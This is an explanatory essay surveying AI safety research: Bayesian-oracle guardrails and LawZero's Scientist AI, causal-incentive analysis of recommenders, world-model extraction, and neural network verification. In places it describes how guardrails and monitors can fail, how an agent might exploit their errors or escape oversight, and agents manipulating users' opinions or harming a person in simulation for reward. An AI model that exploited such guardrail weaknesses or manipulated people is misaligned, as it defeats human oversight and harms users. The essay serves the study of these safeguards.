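An average can still understate a danger if the true theory predicts it but has little weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for upper bounds on risk that hold even then. For their main result, they rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of any action, at any time, is no higher than the highest estimate among the theories kept.

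The power grid example shows how much the guarantee can raise the bound. Model C had a weight of only 0.01 but gave a 0.05 risk of harm. Suppose the true model had a prior probability of 0.1 and the operator wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.005, so model C is included and the bound is 0.05, about a hundred times the weighted average. Setting α to 0.05 would exclude model C and lower the bound to model B's 0.0001, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

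Bengio, Cohen and their colleagues tested the idea on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. There were at most 1,024 theories about the payouts, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a small α rejected almost every action and earned little reward, while one with α close to 1 let the machine explode often. Middling values did about as well as the plain average, which lacks the rigorous bound's guarantee, so the bound gave no clear advantage even in a world this small. The researchers list excessive caution as an open problem, along with estimating the posterior for realistic theories and stopping an agent from exploiting errors in the estimate.

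### From raw text to a released answer

The 2026 design starts by rewriting the training data, a step called *contextualisation*. Suppose a newspaper reports that a compound cures migraine. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would instead store the record "this newspaper reported on 3 May that the compound cures migraine", which is true whether or not the compound works. Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs go into the data as plain facts.

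The claim "the compound cures migraine" then becomes a *latent variable*, something nobody has observed but whose truth would help explain the records. A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. This is meant to make the Predictor learn what is true as well as what people say, because one fact about the compound can account for newspaper articles, patients' reports and trial results at once. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, point out that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, the rewritten data would mostly teach the Predictor about the people making them.

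Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and separating facts from claims looks hard in some cases. A table in a fraudulent drug trial, for example, looks like a set of measurements. If the rewriting program labels it as fact, the posterior has to give it probability 1, and more computing won't correct the error. They advise labeling most sources as claims, which is safer but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

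The last stage is the *scaffold*, ordinary code that decides what to release. It has the Predictor estimate the probability of a designated harm with and without the answer's release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the *log-odds* of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a threshold α (unrelated to the α above). In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction. If the risk without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds from −4.6 to −0.8, an increase of about 3.7.

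This guardrail uses the posterior average, not the worst plausible theory, so the 2024 bound doesn't cover it. Bengio and colleagues recommend a low threshold to allow for errors in the estimates.

### Which training signals the design forbids

*Consequence-invariant training* means that the effects of the model's deployed outputs never influence its updates. A developer may penalise the Predictor for giving the wrong probability of a bank failure, but not for causing one. The rule forbids even a training signal that favours good consequences.

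The rule excludes most of the reinforcement learning now in use. Training on human approval breaks it because the reward depends on how an answer affects the rater. Training an agent on its success in an environment also breaks it, as does optimising for effects that a model only predicts. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the Predictor by how well each did after release. The rule covers business decisions too, because a company that kept whichever Predictor pleased its customers would be selecting it for its effects on them. A reward for matching a fixed answer key seems to be allowed, since nothing the answer causes can change the key.

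The reason for the rule is clearest when a forecast can make itself true. Suppose a weak bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a higher forecast would frighten depositors and raise the chance to 98%. Forecasts of 20% and 98% would then both be correct once published. Forecasts are commonly scored by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, with lower scores being better. The 20% forecast would average 0.50 and the 98% forecast 0.10, so training on the outcomes of published forecasts would favour the forecast that makes the bank more likely to fail.

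Under the consequence-invariant rule, the Predictor learns from a fixed set of past records and answers questions of the form "if we publish q, how likely is the bank to fail?" In the do-notation introduced earlier, the publication of q is an intervention, and no training signal flows back through it. The scaffold then chooses between 20% and 98% by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies how to handle several self-consistent predictions, also places this choice in the scaffold. The choice still affects the world, but people can see who made it and why. The approach needs accurate answers to the "if we publish q" questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem.

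Bengio and colleagues also formally define training as consequence-invariant if relabelling possible futures never changes the probability of an update, provided the relabelling leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. One such relabelling might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss. They illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor whose behaviour is symmetric between positive and negative numbers can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It can still steer towards 0, which is unchanged when positive and negative are swapped.

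This example shows how much the protection depends on finding a symmetry. It isn't obvious what equally probable future would mirror one in which an AI escapes human oversight. If there is none, the formal condition does nothing to prevent the escape. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. They also acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule is unsettled.

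### The theorem

Let H be a harmful event, and let a(Q) be the increase in the log-odds of H from deploying a predictor Q behind its guardrail for the whole period of use, compared with deploying a system that never answers. Q is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds the limit A_safe that the designers set. Danger is measured under the ideal posterior, so a predictor that overlooks a hazard counts as safe if the data contain no sign of that hazard.

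Training involves chance, through the random starting weights and the order of the examples, so the result after t steps is a draw from a probability distribution ν_t over predictors. The loss J(Q) measures how far Q is from the posterior and is zero only when they agree. Divide the possible losses into narrow *loss bands* of equal width, so that predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate. Two quantities then matter:

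- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every training step t,

> ν_t(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof first bounds the dangerous share within each band. After t steps, that share is at most C_bad times its value before training, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is a weighted average of the bands' shares, so it can't exceed that figure. For example, if in each band at most one untrained predictor in a million is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

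The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. This is a weak condition because a share can't exceed 1, so a finite C_bad always exists if every band starts with at least some fixed positive share of dangerous predictors. But once C_bad reaches 1/R_shell, the bound is 1 and the theorem gives no information, so the rarity of dangerous predictors before training helps only if training doesn't undo it.

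A simpler result in the paper's first appendix needs neither number. If training brings the Predictor Q_t ever closer to the posterior P_n, and the posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail, then

> a(Q_t) → a(P_n) ≤ A_safe as t → ∞.

This is easier to believe, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computing, and real training stops well before that. The main theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before that limit. The kind of convergence the paper assumes also allows large errors on rare questions, which an attacker might look for.

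Neither result establishes whether the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The threshold α applies to one answer at a time, while A_safe applies to the whole deployment. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. The slot-machine experiment had the same problem, since 25 actions that each carry a permitted 10% risk of explosion give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume safety over the whole deployment, perhaps by dividing a fixed total of permitted risk among the answers.

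### Twenty errors or one flaw

The argument that R_shell is small assumes that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the guardrail underestimates the risk 20 times. If each underestimate has an independent probability of 0.1, the chance of all 20 is 0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example in which the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot. The guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 healthy users for the chatbot to harm them gradually. If each error has an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

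If a single flaw, with a probability of 0.01, causes all 20 underestimates, the chance of disaster is at least 0.01, which is 10¹⁸ times the figure for independent errors. The number of errors then hardly matters, because they have a common cause.

Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence and call the chatbot calculation illustrative. The theorem would still hold with R_shell at 0.01, but the bound would be no better than 1%, even if training didn't increase the dangerous share at all. They exclude this case with a separate assumption, in the paper's second appendix, that dangerous patterns of error are exponentially rare within every loss band. To cover flaws that training introduces, they also need C_bad to be small. The appendix gives the following bound for the dangerous share of one band:

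> exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how unusual the dangerous errors are. N is the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. K₀ allows for an initial distribution that favours those patterns, and K allows for training that favours them. The hope is that dΨ is enormous and the other terms are modest.

In the easiest case, a predictor's errors point in a random direction in a d-dimensional space, and m of those dimensions matter for the harm. If d is 10,000 and m is 100, those 100 dimensions contain 1% of the squared error on average, and the chance that they contain 5% or more is below about 10⁻⁸⁹. But a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so its errors don't point in random directions. For example, a mistake about a drug affects every answer that involves the drug. Bengio and colleagues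 acknowledge that the exponent that makes the chance so small can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions in which many networks with similar loss differ.

A predictor could have this kind of flaw if it modeled the world in detail but left out the effects of releasing an answer. It would give the same probability of harm with and without the release, so the estimated increase would always be zero and the guardrail would let every answer through. In the chatbot example, this omission alone would produce all 10,000 errors. The flaw requires no hidden goal and doesn't depend on any reward, so consequence-invariant training doesn't protect against it.

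The paper requires training to include enough questions about harm, so this flaw would raise the loss and move the predictor into a worse band. But R_shell is the maximum over all bands, including the bad ones. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from their argument, but their definition of a dangerous predictor doesn't depend on motives, so R_shell still includes this flaw. A hidden goal would be another shared cause of errors, since a single goal can coordinate any number of them.

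The evidence for a small R_shell is so far a structural argument, which Bengio and colleagues say nobody has formally established for any specific threat. They propose training many predictors, attacking them, and counting how many within a narrow loss band are dangerous. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. The untrained population is even harder to sample, because a random network almost never reaches a low loss. For this, they suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy.

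### Objections, replies and exclusions

A long-standing worry about powerful predictors is that training might accidentally produce one containing a process that pursues its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. That expectation relies on the same unproven assumptions about R_shell and C_bad.

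A related objection is that a model's answers may not reflect its internal representations. The design addresses this by requiring the Predictor to reason through explicit statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. This covers only knowledge that can be put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is only partly solved.

Most text outside mathematics and science consists of claims, so the Predictor might never properly learn what it means for a statement about politics, for example, to be true. The reply is that true facts give the shortest explanation of what many different people say. This seems plausible for the shape of the Earth, but less so for subjects on which most sources make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases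 or translates the question.

Critics may also doubt that a system without goals can compete with agents that run experiments and use tools. LawZero's answer is to put the agency in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. But the theorem covers only the Predictor, and the paper leaves safety arguments for agents built on it to future work. It also excludes:

- deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor;
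- questions designed to trick the Predictor, and training data or priors chosen to steer it;
- several Predictors interacting with one another.

The exclusions matter because LawZero wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents, which may learn to produce exactly the inputs it misjudges. Little outside criticism of the theorem has been published yet. *AI Safety* (2026) welcomes the separation of prediction from action, but treats the Predictor as one layer of protection that needs independent verification and operational controls.

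### Experiments and computing

LawZero has not published a test of the Predictor. In the one experiment on LawZero's research page, existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model can tell it is in training, but not to whether consequence-invariant training works. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as under construction, with plans to evaluate each component in turn. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

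Nobody has published an estimate of the computing power needed to approximate the posterior at the scale of a frontier model. According to the 2025 paper, researchers had tried the relevant methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to write down. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns from the same data and computing power, but they haven't tested this. Their design starts from random weights, not an existing language model, so LawZero would have to pay for a full training run. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting an existing model could give early evidence at lower cost, though such a model would already have learned to imitate people.

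There is no published figure for the cost of rewriting the data either, but a rough calculation suggests it needn't be the main expense. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and running a finished model takes about two. If the rewriting model had a tenth as many weights as the Predictor, and wrote as many tokens as it read, rewriting would add about 7% to the computation needed for one training pass through the data. Checking the results could cost much more, especially if people had to do it.

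The design also needs more computing for every answer, because the scaffold requires at least three estimates: the answer itself, the risk if it releases the answer, and the risk if it doesn't. If the Explainer supplied 20 sets of five statements for each estimate, one answer would take about 360 evaluations of the Predictor, not counting any search for a forecast that remains correct once published. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and was seeking money from the Canadian government, partly to pay for computing.

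## Causal theory: which incentives a training objective creates

Consequence-invariant training rules out most reinforcement learning, so a developer who wants to keep using rewards needs another way to avoid bad incentives. The first step is to find out which effects a particular reward makes worth seeking. The developer can do this with a *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of the system and its surroundings, without analysing the network's weights. If the diagram shows an unwanted incentive, the developer can sometimes change the reward to remove that incentive and keep the others.

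### Reading incentives from a diagram

An influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are an agent's decisions, some are its rewards, and the rest describe its environment. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding. Analysts traditionally used these diagrams to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a system trained on a given reward would do.

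One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Two paths lead from its decision to its reward:

> posts → clicks
>
> posts → user's opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user. They don't want it to get clicks by changing the user's opinions, for instance by showing polarising posts that make the user more predictable. Everitt and colleagues give tests for four incentives that a diagram like this can reveal.

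| Incentive | Meaning | Test on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Seeing X before deciding could raise the reward | If the agent could see X, X would carry information about the reward beyond what the decision and the other observations already give |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy reacts to changes in X | A directed path runs from X to the decision, ignoring observations that carry no useful information |
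| Value of control | Setting X could raise the reward | A directed path runs from X to the reward, with the same exception |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent can affect its reward by influencing X | A directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward |

If a diagram fails one of these tests, no system that fits the diagram has the incentive. If it passes, at least one such system has the incentive, but the one being studied may not. For example, a recommender has no incentive to change a user's opinions if the user clicks equally often whatever those opinions are, even though the diagram has the arrows that allow the incentive.

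The tests can give results that aren't obvious from a list of inputs. Suppose a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school people attend, and the school affects their grades, while gender affects neither. The model then has a response incentive on race even though race isn't an input, which means every optimal policy would give some applicants a different prediction if their race had been different. It has no response incentive on gender, although gender is an input. The university can remove the incentive on race by withholding the school from the model, but the model then loses the information the school provides about grades.

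### Influence as a means to reward

For safety, the most useful of the four is the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent observes,

> E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and U(X_d) is the reward the agent would get if it acted as before but X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if changing the copy that acts through X changes the reward.

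Suppose a recommender can show item A or item B. Item A gets 10 clicks and doesn't change the user's opinions. Item B would get 9 clicks without changing the user's opinions, but it shifts them and gets 4 more. B is optimal, with 13 clicks. If the recommender showed B but the user kept the opinions they would have had after seeing A, B would get only 9 clicks. Because 9 differs from 13, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions.

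### Rewarding only some of the paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing such incentives by calculating the reward as if the agent had no influence on the protected variable. The paper calls a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political opinions are one example, because ranking them may be unethical. Another is the computer memory that holds an agent's reward function, because an agent that rewrites it can also delete the penalty for doing so.

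Let Z be the delicate variables, a an action the agent might take now, and π the policy it will follow afterwards. Let ā be a default action, and Z_ā the values that Z would have taken after it. The path-specific objective scores each action by

> score(a) = U(a, π, Z_ā),

with the same chance events in the real and the imagined history. The full definition also subtracts the reward for the default action, but this is the same for every a and so doesn't affect the choice. No directed path now runs from the action through Z to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over Z.

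| Clicks | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| With opinions at their natural value | 10 | 9 |
| Added by shifted opinions | 0 | 4 |
| Score under the ordinary objective | 10 | 13 |
| Score under the path-specific objective | 10 | 9 |

Under the path-specific objective, the agent picks A, and the platform loses 3 of its 13 clicks, or 23%. This is the capability lost by using the method in this example, but the amount depends entirely on how much the agent could have gained through the forbidden path.

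The loss can be much larger. In a comment on an essay discussed below, one reader imagines a site that suggests five posts in turn to a user who leaves as soon as one fails to interest them. The user clicks on a cat post with probability 50% and on a first panda post with probability 40%, but anyone who clicks on a panda post will click on every later one. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97. The path-specific objective scores the posts as if the user's opinions stayed at their original value, which gives the pandas only 0.66, so it chooses the cats and loses just over half the clicks.

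Farquhar and colleagues built a small simulation in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can clear the route by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route.

A penalty for pushing would also have worked if the designer had thought of it and made it large enough. The path-specific objective needs no such penalty, and it doesn't require the agent to keep the person's position fixed. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, so its average reward rose to 1.43.

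### The graph, the counterfactual and the choice of what to protect

All this depends on having the right diagram. If the designer leaves out users' opinions and draws one arrow from posts to clicks, the diagram predicts clicks correctly but can't reveal an incentive to change opinions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers often know part of the diagram because they designed the agent and its reward. They know much less about how posts change people. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which language-model agents draw their own influence diagrams and revise them as they work. This saves labour, but the diagram then depends on the judgement of the agent whose behaviour it is meant to improve.

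The tests also give only yes-or-no answers, and Everitt and colleagues proved them for a single decision by a single agent. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe how the tests can fail when two learning systems interact. In *actor-critic* training, one network, the actor, chooses actions and a second, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, which depends on the action but not on what the action does to the world. The diagram therefore shows no incentive for the actor to control the world. But the critic learns to predict real rewards, so the actor behaves as if it had that incentive.

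The same thing could happen to a recommender. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. If that model is trained on ordinary logs in which item B gets 13 clicks, it will predict 13, and the recommender will choose B. They suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered alone. A platform could do this by using only one post per user, but if each user sees 100 posts, it would have to discard 99% of its data.

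Then there is the problem of finding Z_ā, which describes something that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it:

- simulate what the delicate variables would do under a trusted default policy;
- apply a rule for how they usually change by themselves;
- freeze them at their current value.

The simulation is the most principled method but needs the most knowledge. Freezing needs almost none, but a recommender that still relies on users' January interests in December will serve them badly. All three methods remove the incentive even when the estimate is wrong, because the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

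Experiments alone usually can't determine a path-specific score when effects extend over more than one step. Suppose items A and B each keep half their viewers for a long session. Long sessions shift people's opinions, and only people with both a long session and shifted opinions click, ten times each. Each item then averages 5 clicks per viewer. With A as the default, B's path-specific score combines the session length that B causes with the opinions that A would have caused. If the same people have long sessions with either item, the score is 5. If B keeps exactly the people A would have lost, the score is 0, because everyone who stays for B would have kept their original opinions under A. An experiment that shows each person one item gives the same results in both cases. In a simulator, the developer can compute the score by rerunning the same person with the other item.

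The designer also has to decide what to protect. In their recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but not their loyalty to the platform, because they considered it fine to earn loyalty through good service. Another designer might consider loyalty to an addictive service just as delicate, and the mathematics would work for that choice too.

### Influence without an incentive

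An agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still influence it as a side effect. If item B got 11 clicks on its merits instead of 9, it would beat A by 11 to 10 under the path-specific objective. The recommender would show it, and the user's opinions would shift just as much as before. The shift doesn't count in the objective, so the recommender has no incentive to cause or avoid it.

Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate variable is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who knows where to press but stays shut when people fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. They see no general way to prove that a variable is stable, though one harmful accident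 can disprove it.

Their second experiment used a simulated recommender service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the best recommenders replaced the worst. This selection rewarded systems that made their users more active and more predictable. The researchers then changed only the selection score, calculating it with users' preferences held at an estimated natural value. The recommendations stayed about as accurate and preferences drifted less. They still drifted because the simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their preferences.

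The path-specific score added less than 15% to training time, but the network had only one layer of 100 units, and the simulator supplied the counterfactual preferences with almost no extra work. On a real platform, the hard part would probably be building a trustworthy simulator of users. With such a simulator, the extra computation might stay modest, because all the candidate actions at a given moment can share one simulated default future. Ten candidates would then require eleven simulations instead of ten.

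In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) raise the more serious objection that the agent may keep manipulating people through a proxy. They consider a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent. If the opponent wields a flashy, expensive mace, the player comes to overrate maces and buys one. The designer protects the player's opinion of the weapons by having the system predict purchases as if that opinion hadn't changed.

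But the match also teaches the player how to use a mace, and nobody in the data has learned to use a mace without also coming to overrate it. The system could attribute the purchases to either the changed opinion or the new skill, since both fit the data equally well. If it attributes them to the skill, it will predict a purchase even with the opinion held fixed, and it will keep matching new players with mace-wielders. Rare exceptions may not help much. If the only players who learned the skill without changing their opinion were artists who liked the look of the mace, the system would base its treatment of all players on those artists.

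In the discussion below the essay, the incentives researchers agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to do so. They had added the word "instrumental" to the name of their concept to make this clearer. Armstrong replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to act as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose, even when the diagram shows no incentive to do so. This seems right whenever the reward model has to extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data, which a path-specific objective requires.

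### Whether capable agents already contain a causal model

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) argues that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model of its environment, and that people can extract it. This responds to critics who doubt that causal safety methods are practical because causal models of realistic settings are so hard to learn. The paper's theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision after learning how its environment has changed. An agent's *regret* is the reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret stays small across a large enough family of changes, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its reward. For small regrets, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret.

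The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for taking the hill road when it is dry, 1 for taking the valley road when the hill is icy, and 0 otherwise. We tell it that with probability q somebody has iced the hill, and that otherwise the weather decides. If natural ice has probability p, the total probability of ice is q + (1 − q)p, and the best choice switches from the hill to the valley when this reaches one half. A robot that switches at q = 0.375 must be acting on p = 0.2. Repeating this with mixtures of changes to every relevant variable reveals the probabilities and the arrows of the causal graph.

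Extracting a world model from an agent requires an agent that copes with changes to every variable in its environment, and someone who can test it under all those changes. Watching the agent in normal conditions isn't enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of two world models that fit the same observations but favour opposite decisions after an intervention. The extracted model also covers only the causes of the agent's reward, so it may leave out a harm that doesn't affect the reward.

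Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision doesn't change its environment, which excludes most robots. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed that assumption. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to n successive steps with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

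> √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 51 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.14 for a transition that happens half the time. For a transition that happens once in 1,000 times, the bound is about 0.009, which is nine times the transition's probability. So an agent can be very capable and still have a poor model of rare accidents, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent which optimises only the immediate result of each action needs no world model. There may therefore be no world model to extract from agents that developers deliberately make short-sighted, as in myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Even for far-sighted agents, their result doesn't show which of two variables that change together causes the other.

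Later theorems rely on weaker assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. But a theorem about agents that generalise well does not show how to train such an agent. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is intractable in practice when experiments are limited.

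*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent has low regret on average. It shows that even a perfect extraction from the agent's choices can recover what would follow from each action but not, in general, how the outcomes of two different actions are related in the same case. A path-specific objective may need that information. In the example of the long sessions, a model recovered from the most capable recommender would still give 5 clicks for each item, and the developer would still have to make an assumption about whether the people who stay for B are the same ones who would have stayed for A.

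## Verification tests: what can be proved about a trained network, and at what cost

Neural network verifiers use a trained network's weights, which a causal influence diagram leaves out, to try to prove that the network's outputs have a stated property for every input in a given set. They now prove or disprove most of the properties that researchers test on networks with up to a few million weights. But most of those properties concern tiny changes to an input, and a safety argument for a general-purpose AI system would need much more than that.

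### Bounding every output at once

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

> h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The operation max(0, z) is a *ReLU*, the most common way to make a network nonlinear. Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1, and we want to prove that y is never below −0.3.

*Bound propagation* carries a range of values through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals with centre c and radius r. A layer that computes Wx + b gives a new centre Wc + b and a new radius |W|r, where |W| is the matrix W with its minus signs removed. The radii add up because the inputs could all be off in the worst direction at once. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have centre 1 and radius 0.2, so they lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The ReLUs don't change these ranges because they are positive. The output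 then has centre 0 and radius 0.4, which proves only that y is at least −0.4.

The bound is correct but too weak. For y to reach −0.4, h₁ would have to be 0.8 and h₂ 1.2, which would require x₁ to be both 0.9 and 1.1. Intervals can't rule this out because they don't record that both hidden units depend on the same input, and the error usually grows with each layer. But computing them takes only about twice the work of running the network once, so they are practical to use during training. The best methods for training networks so that their properties can be proved still rely on them, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026).

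*Linear bounds* describe each neuron with a formula in the inputs instead of only a range. Both ReLUs in the example always receive positive numbers, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. In the output, x₁ cancels and leaves y = 2x₂, which is at least −0.2. This bound is exact and proves the property at once.

It is harder when a ReLU's input can have either sign. Let x₁ lie between 0 and 0.2 instead, so that both sums range from −0.1 to 0.3. The verifier now encloses each bent ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve and has the formula 0.75z + 0.075. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.75, the verifier gets

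> y ≥ 0.75(x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 = 1.5x₂ − 0.075 ≥ −0.225.

The true minimum is −0.2, and intervals give a lower bound of −0.3. A slope of 0 would also have given −0.3, so the choice of slope matters. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

### Splitting the problem

When a bound is too weak, the verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each one separately, a method called *branch and bound*. In the first example, it could split the range of x₁ at 1.0. With x₁ between 0.9 and 1.0, the hidden units lie between 0.8 and 1.1, and intervals give y ≥ −0.3. The other half gives the same bound, so intervals alone now prove the property.

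Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. To prove y ≥ −0.21 with intervals, the verifier would have to split the range of x₁ into 20 pieces. If ten inputs each needed 20 pieces, the verifier would have to check about 10¹³ boxes, and a network that takes a small colour photograph has thousands of inputs.

Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on ReLUs. In the second example, the verifier can remove the whole error with one split, by considering separately the cases where h₂'s input is negative and where it is positive. In the negative case, h₂ is 0 and y can't be below 0. In the positive case, h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂ and h₁ is at least x₁ + x₂, so y ≥ 2x₂ ≥ −0.2.

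A typical verifier combines these steps:

1. It searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient towards bad outputs.
2. If it finds none, it computes bounds, and stops if they prove the property.
3. Otherwise it splits on an input or an undecided ReLU and repeats the process on each part.

The verifier finishes when it has proved every part or found a counterexample. Once it has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods give the exact minimum. The procedure is therefore complete for ReLU networks in exact arithmetic. But n undecided ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of signs, and in the worst case the verifier has to check all of them. At a million combinations per second, 60 undecided ReLUs would take about 36,000 years.

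### The worst case and the usual case

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a simple property is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in the proof in 2021 and showed that the result holds even for networks with one hidden layer. If P ≠ NP, as almost all computer scientists believe, no algorithm can settle every such question in time polynomial in the network's size.

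A network can encode a logic puzzle, which is why the problem is so hard. In the puzzle 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. One ReLU per clause computes

> max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A second output adds up x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if each x is exactly 0 or 1. Asking whether the first output can be 1 while the second is 0 is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

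This result limits what a verifier can do on the hardest networks of each size, but a particular network may be easier. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a test of 100 random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables each. A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but α,β-CROWN solved all 100 puzzles.

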